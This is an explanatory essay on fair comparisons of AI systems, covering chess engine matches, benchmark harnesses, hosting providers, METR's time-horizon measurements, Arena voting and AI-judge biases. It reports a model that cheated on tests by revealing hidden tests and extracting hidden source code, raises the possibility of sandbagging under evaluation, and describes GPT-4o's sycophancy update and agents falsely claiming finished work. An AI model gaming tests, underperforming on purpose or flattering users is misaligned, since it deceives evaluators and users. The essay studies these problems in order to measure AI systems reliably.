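The chess matches between AlphaZero and Stockfish show how hard it is to give two systems equal conditions when they can't use the same processors. Stockfish is an open-source program that searches tens of millions of positions per second and, at the time of the matches, judged them with rules that people had designed and tuned. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to pick out promising moves, so it searches only about a thousandth as many positions.

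*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports a 100-game match in which AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. With draws counted as half a win, it scored 64%, a rating lead of 100 points.

AlphaZero and Stockfish each had exactly one minute per move. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, objected that this was unfair, in comments that Doggers published in full in *AlphaZero Chess*. Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into making it recognise critical positions and spend extra time on them, and a fixed minute per move made this feature useless. Romstad also complained that DeepMind had used a year-old version with far more search threads than anyone had properly tested. He thought its hash table, which stores positions the program has already examined, was much too small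 for that many threads. Another critic, quoted in The Register's *Checkmate* (2017), pointed out that most chess competitions give each player a total time for the whole game.

Other critics objected to the hardware and the openings. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura said that AlphaZero was using a Google supercomputer while Stockfish ran on something like his laptop. In the computer-chess forum post *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong*, Vinvin wrote that Stockfish had no opening book, whereas AlphaZero had kept its opening knowledge from its training games.

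Some of these objections are stronger than others. AlphaZero did use 5,000 of Google's specialised chips (TPUs) to generate its training games, but it played the match on a single machine with four. The short clock may have helped Stockfish in one respect, because Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero gained more than Stockfish from extra thinking time. But Romstad's main objections still hold. DeepMind had switched off one of Stockfish's strengths and run it with settings that its developers wouldn't have chosen. DeepMind could have avoided most of the dispute by asking them beforehand.

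DeepMind played a longer match in early 2018. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2018) reports the result, and *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018) lists some of the match settings.

| | First match | Rematch |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
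| Clock | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 cores, as in a leading computer-chess championship |
| Stockfish's hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's hardware | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs and 44 processor cores |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.5% |
| AlphaZero's rating lead | 100 points | 52 points |

AlphaZero's rating lead fell by about half. Random error doesn't explain the drop, because the 95% intervals for the lead don't overlap. They run from about 68 to 134 points for the first match and from 44 to 60 for the rematch. Romstad had predicted more draws under normal conditions, and the share of draws rose from 72% to 84%. But better conditions for Stockfish may not account for the whole change. Strong programs tend to draw more often when they have longer to think, and Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress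 the Elo scale. DeepMind had also updated AlphaZero between the matches. The first match probably exaggerated AlphaZero's lead, as critics said, but AlphaZero was still stronger than Stockfish in the rematch, winning 155 of the 161 decisive games.

DeepMind tested the remaining objections in separate matches. AlphaZero got almost the same result against the newest development version of Stockfish, according to Pete. With a strong opening book, Stockfish won a substantial number of games as White but still lost the match. AlphaZero had no book and chose some of its opening moves at random so that the programs wouldn't repeat games, and it lost some games as a result.

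DeepMind could not run Stockfish and AlphaZero on the same hardware without severely handicapping one of them, because Stockfish can't use TPUs and AlphaZero was designed for TPUs or graphics processors. It therefore gave each program the hardware it was built for and kept only the time limits equal, which mixes the two matching rules.

It also varied the programs' thinking time. AlphaZero still beat Stockfish with a tenth of its opponent's time, and Pete reports that Stockfish came out ahead only when it had thirty times as much as AlphaZero. For programs like these, halving the thinking time has roughly the same effect as halving the processor's speed. So even if AlphaZero's hardware was three times too powerful, as a critic might believe, these matches show that removing the advantage would not have changed the winner. When two systems can't share the same conditions, varying the disputed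 resource until the result changes is probably the best method available.

The time handicap doesn't answer objections about training. Romstad called it highly misleading for DeepMind to say that AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish after four hours of learning, given the hardware it used in those hours. This is a fair objection to a claim about efficient learning, but it is irrelevant to which finished program plays better chess.

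### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A similar dispute arose over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple video games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and the score compares the player's number of actions with the number people needed. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features designed by OpenAI. OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated the benchmark with a score of 99.9%.

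The harnesses differ in what the model retains between moves. In the Standard harness, the model selects which notes to keep. In the other harness, it also keeps its private reasoning, and the software compresses the game record when it grows too long.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made the case for these features two months earlier, using GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced this cut-off with a summary, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

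The Astra gap may therefore mean that the Standard harness understated what the model could do. The adapter contains no solutions to the games, and any developer can use the same features. ARC Prize thinks the two harnesses test different things. It wants a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models, and believes a truly general AI should be able to cope with it. TNW distinguishes the model, which OpenAI sells, from the model together with its software, which achieved the 99.9%.

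These readings are compatible, but each supports only certain comparisons. Many news reports, including one by TNW, set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. With both models on that harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, still a large improvement. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with the score of another company's model is fair only if that model had equally good software. TNW reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. The adapter seems the closer match for a comparison with people, because a person playing the games also remembers the reasons for their last move.

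ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort and published the cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
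| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off, so the choice of harness mattered more than the effort setting. In both harnesses, the run with the most reasoning was the cheapest, probably because a model that works out a game sooner needs fewer moves to finish it. An evaluator who wants to match budgets must therefore specify whether they are matching effort or dollars. Two runs at the same effort level can cost very different amounts, and in both harnesses a dollar limit would first have affected the run with reasoning switched off.

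### Harnesses and hosting providers

The effect also appears outside video games. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, Epoch AI found that changing the harness alone moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the score of Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15. Differences between leading models on such tests are often smaller. Simpler tests are less sensitive to the set-up. When Epoch varied the prompt and the randomness setting for one model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. Epoch saw differences of this size even when it repeated the same set-up.

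The company that hosts the model can matter even more. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, and many companies then run the model for paying customers. Epoch tested several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts and averaged four runs for each. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on the best of 15 hosts and below 40% on the worst, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

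Such a gap partly reflects faults in how providers served the model, rather than a loss of knowledge. Some providers refused requests when they received too many, and some returned empty or unfinished answers. Others cut answers off at a lower token limit than they advertised. One never received the reasoning-effort setting for another model, gpt-oss, so all three of its effort levels scored the same. Epoch counted an error as a wrong answer if three retries didn't fix it, whereas it normally clears up errors before publishing benchmark scores. The 40-point range therefore shows what can happen to a careless evaluator, and it overstates the difference a careful one would find.

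These errors are a particular problem when comparing an open model with a closed one. The closed model usually runs on its developer's own service, while the evaluator may have to find a host for the open model. The open model's developer often has a service too, but Epoch points out that evaluators may not trust it with private test questions. Hosts also served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than an established model, Qwen3. So an open model is likely to look weakest in the weeks after its release, when most people want to know how good it is.

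Evaluators can misuse even the developer's own service. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reported that its model scored 23 points higher on tau-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, through its own programming interface than through the common standard one. The figure is the company's own, but it fits the pattern. Before trusting a comparison, an evaluator should check that each model can reproduce a known score in the new set-up.

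### Why a failure is only a lower bound

In all these cases, a system that solves a task honestly can solve it at least sometimes, but one that fails might have succeeded with a different prompt, budget or harness. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with no change to its weights. Taking the first score as the limit of its capability would have been wrong by a factor of almost three, and the second score may also be too low. A model might even underperform on purpose if it recognised that it was being tested and had learned to hide what it could do.

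Failing to bring out a system's full ability causes more trouble in a comparison than in a test of one system. Suppose a trial shows that system A can solve at least 60% of a set of tasks and system B at least 40%. A isn't necessarily more capable, because B's true figure could be 80%. The 20-point lead is evidence about capability only if the evaluators put similar effort and skill into getting good results from both.

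The number of attempts can also decide which system wins. Suppose A always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while B has a 30% chance of solving any task on each attempt. With one attempt per task, A leads by 50% to 30%. With two attempts, the systems are nearly level, and with ten, B solves 97% while A still solves 50%. These results are equally correct but apply to different uses. If a user can easily recognise a good answer, for example by checking it with a computer program, ten attempts may be realistic. If each attempt is an irreversible action, only the first one counts.

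Systems given the same limit on attempts may not make the same number of them. Chen and colleagues allowed every search in their contest up to 100 experiments. In a harness called Arbor, the searches with Opus 5 used 54 on average, and those with Astra used fewer than 15. These results are fair evidence of how Astra performs in Arbor when left alone, but weak evidence of what it could have achieved with all 100 experiments.

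Evaluators sometimes raise the budget until the score stops improving and treat that score as the system's maximum. This is better than stopping at an arbitrary point, but it can mislead, because a plateau shows the limit of one set-up and is much weaker evidence about set-ups nobody has tried. On ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness, Astra gained 16 points when the effort rose from medium to high, then 4.5 points at the next step and 3.4 at the last. With better memory it scored close to 100%, though someone who had only the Standard results might have guessed that it could not get much beyond 65%.

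### Scores that are too high

The lower bound assumes that successes are genuine. A success can mislead if the model saw the test's questions or answers during training, which is called contamination. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended that developers stop using that benchmark, partly because it was increasingly contaminated. If only one of the two models has seen the answers, giving both the same time limit and harness doesn't remove its advantage.

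A model can also find the answers during the trial. The Decoder reports that IQuest-Coder, a 40-billion-parameter model, beat much larger competitors on SWE-bench. The test environment accidentally included the later history of each software project, where the model read the repairs it was supposed to make. The result attracted a lot of attention before a developer noticed the mistake.

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, faced a harder case when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR summarises a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. It counts a model as cheating when the model improves its result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In some of its trial submissions, Sol included code that revealed the hidden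 tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
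| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Counting the runs as failures assumes that Sol would have failed all of those tasks without the loophole. That is reasonable for measuring how often the model completes work by permitted means, but it could understate capability, because a model may take a shortcut even when it could have solved the task properly. Counting the runs as successes assumes that Sol would have solved all of the tasks anyway, and it rewards the cheating.

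Leaving the runs out assumes that the remaining tasks are representative. They weren't, because the exclusions left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which it trusts its set of tasks.

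Sol's ranking depends on the same choice. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, whereas over 270 hours would put it far ahead of both. METR judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had given it. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post, although METR says their review didn't change its conclusions.

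Both systems need the same scoring rule, but that is not enough here. If evaluators catch one model's cheating more often than the other's, the model that hides it better will get credit for more false successes. METR also believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of a task affect how often a model cheats, so the same prompt may lead one model to cheat and not the other. It is better to close the loophole, state plainly what is forbidden, and run the affected tasks again with both systems. This takes more work than rescoring the old runs, but it provides the missing evidence about whether the model could have solved those tasks honestly.

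## Contests decided by human votes or AI judges

When two AI systems each write a letter of complaint, evaluators ask people or another AI system which letter is better. No rules or test programs can determine the winner, as they can in chess or coding tasks. The result therefore depends partly on the judge's tastes and mistakes.

### One contest on Arena

The best-known contest of this kind takes place on Arena (formerly LMArena), which academic researchers started in 2023. A user types a prompt, and the site sends it to two models and shows their answers side by side without names. The user votes for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad", and only then sees which models wrote them. Arena ignores votes cast after the names appear, so a famous brand helps a model only if voters recognise its style.

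Arena then fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes. If a model has 1,000 votes against opponents of equal strength, another win raises its rating by about a third of a point, far less than the rating's standard error of about 11 points. Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require at least 1,000 votes before a model enters the leaderboard. Arena now also shows the best and worst ranks that the margins of error allow beside each model's rank, so readers can see which neighbouring models are effectively tied.

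By its own count in 2026, Arena had more than 10 million monthly users, who had cast over 82 million votes.

### What a vote measures

*Chatbot Arena*, presented in 2024 by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". The quantity it estimates is roughly the probability that a visitor to the site prefers one model's answer to another's on a prompt the visitor chose. A company that makes a chatbot for the general public has good reason to want this number.

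Whether the number also tracks capability depends on whether voters can recognise a good answer. Someone who asks for a web page can open it and click the buttons. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* says that winning such a contest takes whatever skills are needed to build an appealing application that works as the user intended. But a user who asks whether two drugs are safe together usually can't check the answer, and may vote for whichever one sounds more confident. Votes are therefore better evidence of capability on tasks where users can check the result themselves. They probably also separate weak models from middling ones better than they separate the strongest models from each other, because the strongest models' mistakes are harder to spot.

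The results also depend on the prompts. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded long documents, and that its users skewed towards software developers. One released set of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mentioned Chaucer.

The mix of prompts also changes over time. Prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model that was good at Russian could rise in the rankings without changing, as long as it stayed in the pool. Singh and colleagues simulated four models whose contests moved from one type of task to another halfway through. Retiring one model at that point changed the final order, because all its results came from before the change.

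### How judges err

Human votes are slow to collect, so many evaluators give the prompt and both answers to a language model and ask it for a verdict. Each verdict can cost as little as a tenth of a cent. Researchers test such a judge for bias by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as which answer comes first, and checking whether the verdict changes.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 AI judges. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five of the same judges.

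| Judge | Order bias (Norman and colleagues) | Length bias, ordinary answers (Norman and colleagues) | Length bias, padded answers (Soumik) | Formatting bias (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | 0.003 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.001 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.008 | 0.004 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.045 | 0.003 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 0.001 | +0.44 | +0.40 |

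Each judge saw every pair in both orders, so a judge with no position bias would choose each position half the time. The order column shows how far each judge departs from that. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose one position 62.5% of the time, and the worst of the 21 judges, Qwen 3 8B, did so 69% of the time. Qwen 3 8B's answers were also extremely consistent when it was asked the same question again, so an evaluator who only repeated the questions would have thought it reliable.

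Soumik found almost no order bias in any of the five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. But that test used two identical answers and allowed the judge to call a tie, the obvious verdict. Order can influence a judge more when the answers differ and the choice between them is close.

The two studies disagree more sharply about length. Norman and colleagues conclude that the bias towards long answers has become very small, but they measured the correlation between length and verdicts across ordinary answers, which differ in many other ways. Soumik tested the effect of length more directly, by padding answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding content. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the padded version 40 percentage points more often than the original. Claude and GPT-4o chose it slightly less often than the original, but the test used only 50 pairs, so those small differences could easily be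 chance. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that assess images as well as text are also biased by wordiness, and are more sensitive to it than to order.

Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's study. Four of the five judges strongly preferred an answer in markdown, which adds headings, bold type and lists, to the same content in plain prose. To check whether the markdown versions were easier to read, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while the four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time on the same pairs. Thirty pairs is a small sample, but the highest of those rates is hard to explain as a preference for readable text that the judges share with people.

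AI judges can also favour their own writing, which matters most when the judge or a closely related model is a contestant. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes earlier work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that the preference may extend to any text with low perplexity, meaning text that the judge can easily predict. If so, choosing a judge from another company helps only partly, because two companies may train their models on similar text and give them similar styles. However, when Soumik's judges compared answers by Gemini and Claude, they did not consistently favour their own model family.

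### Correcting the errors

The simplest correction for position bias is to show the judge every pair in both orders. Suppose two answers are equally good and the judge picks whichever comes first 70% of the time. A system that always goes first wins 70% of the contests, but if each system goes first half the time, both win 50%. Swapping the order doesn't correct a judge's preference for longer answers or certain formatting, because these features are the same in either position.

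Soumik's most successful method combined swapping the order of the answers with a scoring guide and an instruction to reason step by step. Conflicting verdicts in the two orders counted as a tie. On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, this raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with the human verdicts by 11.5 percentage points, to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5 points, to 71.0%. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were smaller and not statistically significant. Some of the improvement may come from calling more ties, since people had also judged some of these comparisons to be ties.

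Human voters also respond to length and formatting, and Arena can't ask them to ignore it. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, therefore added style to the Bradley–Terry model. With length as the only style term, the formula becomes

P(left answer wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ_left − θ_right + γz))

where z = (left length − right length) ÷ (left length + right length)

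The fit estimates γ, the effect of length, together with the models' strengths θ. Because the length difference is divided by the total length, 20 extra tokens count for a lot when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens (z = 0.33) and for very little when they have 500 and 520 (z = 0.02). Suppose model A leads B by 50 rating points and always writes answers twice as long. If a length difference of this size is estimated from the votes to be worth 50 points in general, A and B have equal adjusted ratings.

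The adjustment covered length, headings, bold type and lists, with length mattering most. After it was applied, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose considerably. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival vote-based ranking from September 2025 that also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load.

These adjusted ratings aren't necessarily closer to the truth. Li and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may be better, for instance because they show the steps of a calculation. In that case, the adjustment removes credit the model deserved. Separating the effect of length from that of quality would require varying the length of answers at random, as Soumik did with AI judges.

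Arena found two more biases after it began turning some ordinary one-model chats into contests partway through. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. In May 2026, Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry fit.

### Checking an AI judge against people

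Evaluators usually defend an AI judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. Some agreement happens by chance, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa takes into account:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A judge that guesses gets a kappa of about 0, and one that always agrees with people gets 1. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that judges with about 85% agreement had a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but this doesn't fit their numbers. If the three verdicts (A, B and tie) are equally common, chance agreement is one third, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.78. More likely, the 85% leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. If so, much of the gap comes from how the judges handle ties. A claim of "85% agreement with humans" therefore means little unless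 the evaluator explains how they counted ties.

An AI judge's agreement with people also doesn't show that it can identify correct answers. JudgeBench, another test for AI judges, uses pairs of answers in which one is objectively correct. On MT-Bench, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people almost equally often, 84.1% and 84.8% of the time. On JudgeBench, Llama picked the correct answer 66.4% of the time and Opus 95.6%. Llama could therefore be a reasonable substitute for human voters but a poor judge of a mathematics contest.

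### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, and advertised its second place on the leaderboard, then called LMArena. The version that came second was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which the public could not download. The released version came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests so people could look at the answers. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also said it would tighten its rules.

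Both ranks could be accurate, since voters may well have preferred the experimental version's answers. The error was using one model's result to advertise another, much as with the two versions of o3.

Online critics also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, denied this and said the uneven quality users noticed came from services that had not yet set up the model properly. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as adding that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results".

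LeCun's statement is compatible with Al-Dahle's denial, because a team can pick a different model for each test without training any of them on the questions. LeCun was leaving to start his own company and had fallen out with Meta's leadership, which is a reason for some caution. But his account matches what LMArena had already found on its own leaderboard.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Singh and colleagues published their audit of the leaderboard later that April. They analysed 2 million contests and 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models competed on the site.

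Their main complaint was that some developers could test many unreleased models privately and publish only the best score. Between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard, and 16 more from Meta on the image leaderboard. They found none from academic laboratories.

They also found that the site showed some developers' models far more often than others. At their peaks, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in 34% of a day's contests, while the highest figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. A model that takes part in more contests gets a more precise rating, and its developer gets more user prompts to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all data and Google 19.2%.

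One experiment tested how much Arena data could help a model, using three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their final training data came from Arena. An AI judge compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
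| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The training closed a gap equivalent to about 200 rating points without improving the model's general knowledge as measured by MMLU. Singh and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, meaning that the model got better at the test but not in general. The MMLU scores support that reading only weakly, because training on conversations may make a model more helpful in conversation without teaching it more facts for a multiple-choice exam. The experiment does show that two models with the same underlying knowledge can score very differently on this kind of test because one developer had more of the right data.

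Part of the advantage may come from familiarity with the questions. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts they collected in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

### The best of ten equal variants

Testing many variants and keeping the best score inflates the result, even if the variants are all equally good. Suppose a developer enters ten models with the same true rating of 1,200, and each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the developer can expect to publish a score of about 1,215.

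| Equal variants tested | Expected excess of the best score, with a standard error of 10 points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

The excess grows slowly with the number of variants and is proportional to the standard error, so four times as many votes would halve it.

Singh and colleagues tried the smallest version of this on the real site by entering the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who publishes only the higher score is exploiting that noise.

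LMArena had a stronger objection to the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a simulation in which testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, although elsewhere it gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants. LMArena pointed out that these figures depend on how widely the simulated scores vary, which the researchers had chosen. A gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, several times the random error of a rating based on a thousand votes. LMArena estimated an excess of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is plausible, because a rough calculation without ties gives 14 points, and ties reduce the random error.

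A spread as wide as 65 points only makes sense if the variants differ in quality, in which case much of the gain is real. Suppose ten variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the standard error is still 10. The best measured score will be about 34 points above the average variant's true rating. On average, about 28 of those points are real and 7 are luck (figures are rounded). If the developer releases that variant, users get a model that voters really prefer, and only the 7 points are misleading. LMArena also made this argument, saying that a good benchmark should help people find the best model.

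A real gain in votes can still be unfair to rivals. A developer that tests 27 variants learns more about what voters like than a developer that tests one, and can choose the variant voters prefer. If voters like long answers with many bullet points, the chosen variant may win on style and be no more capable than the others. More votes would remove the luck from its score but not this advantage.

LMArena also denied giving large companies special treatment. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter several variants if there was room, and that Cohere itself had tested nine models in 2025. However, in the same reply it promised to state clearly that everyone could test multiple variants, which suggests that smaller developers could easily have missed the option. LMArena also objected that an AI judge had decided the ArenaHard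 contests on which Singh and colleagues reported a 112% relative improvement. Those contests are weaker evidence about human votes, although earlier ArenaHard rankings had closely matched the human leaderboard.

### How Arena changed its rules

Arena still lets developers test several variants privately, and it didn't adopt the proposals to publish every score or to set a fixed limit, such as three variants at a time. It deals with the inflation by collecting new votes instead. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, dated September 2025, already marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release.

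New votes aren't subject to the same selection, because the developer has already made its choice. If a score starts 15 points too high and the model then receives as many new votes as it had before, the combined score is still about 7 points too high on average. Arena could remove the excess at once by discarding the old votes, but the margin of error would be wider.

Other rules address the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a score at launch, before the model is generally available, must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The developer must also keep the model available for at least 30 days.

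Arena now keeps a public list of the models it has retired. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that the site had practically stopped showing, compared with 47 officially listed as retired. The April 30 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) allowed the site to show new and leading models more often. The current version says only that models typically have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience. In both versions, Arena reweights the contests so that showing a model more often doesn't push its rating up or down. Reweighting can't make a rarely shown model's rating as precise as more votes would, or give its developer the missing data.

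### An update that users liked and OpenAI withdrew

A model can also win a fair comparison among users and still be a worse product. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also encouraged impulsive decisions and fed users' anger. OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28.

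OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. It scored generally well on OpenAI's internal tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test to weigh against the good results, and it decided to launch.

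The same kind of feedback had helped to train the model. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test was therefore a poor safeguard against sycophancy, because a model that had learned to please users would naturally do well on a test of whether users were pleased.

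OpenAI has since said it will block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when the A/B results are good. Arena has also added rankings that don't rely on votes alone. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models on longer tasks by signals such as whether users download the files or have to ask again. In October, Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) announced an index of how often such agents take unauthorised actions or claim to have finished work that they haven't. A user who sees only a polished final answer could easily vote for an agent that had done either of these things.

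## Government comparisons against reference models

Governments care more about how far one country's developers trail another's than about which model people prefer. Their comparisons grew out of joint tests in late 2024, when the American and British AI institutes examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and compared their scores with those of earlier models. The American institute is now CAISI, which President Trump's AI Action Plan directs to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. Because CAISI is also part of NIST's efforts to advance American leadership in AI, it isn't a neutral evaluator, and its choice of tests deserves scrutiny.

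### The test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI published its evaluation of V4 Pro, a Chinese model, on May 1, 2026. CAISI had committed in advance to nine benchmarks in five domains, so it couldn't drop a test after seeing that the model did well on it.

| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
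| Software engineering | PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| | Overall rating | 800 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 |

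Two of the benchmarks, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, are held out. CAISI built PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language. The ARC-AGI-2 tasks are only "semi-private", because a few outside parties may have seen them.

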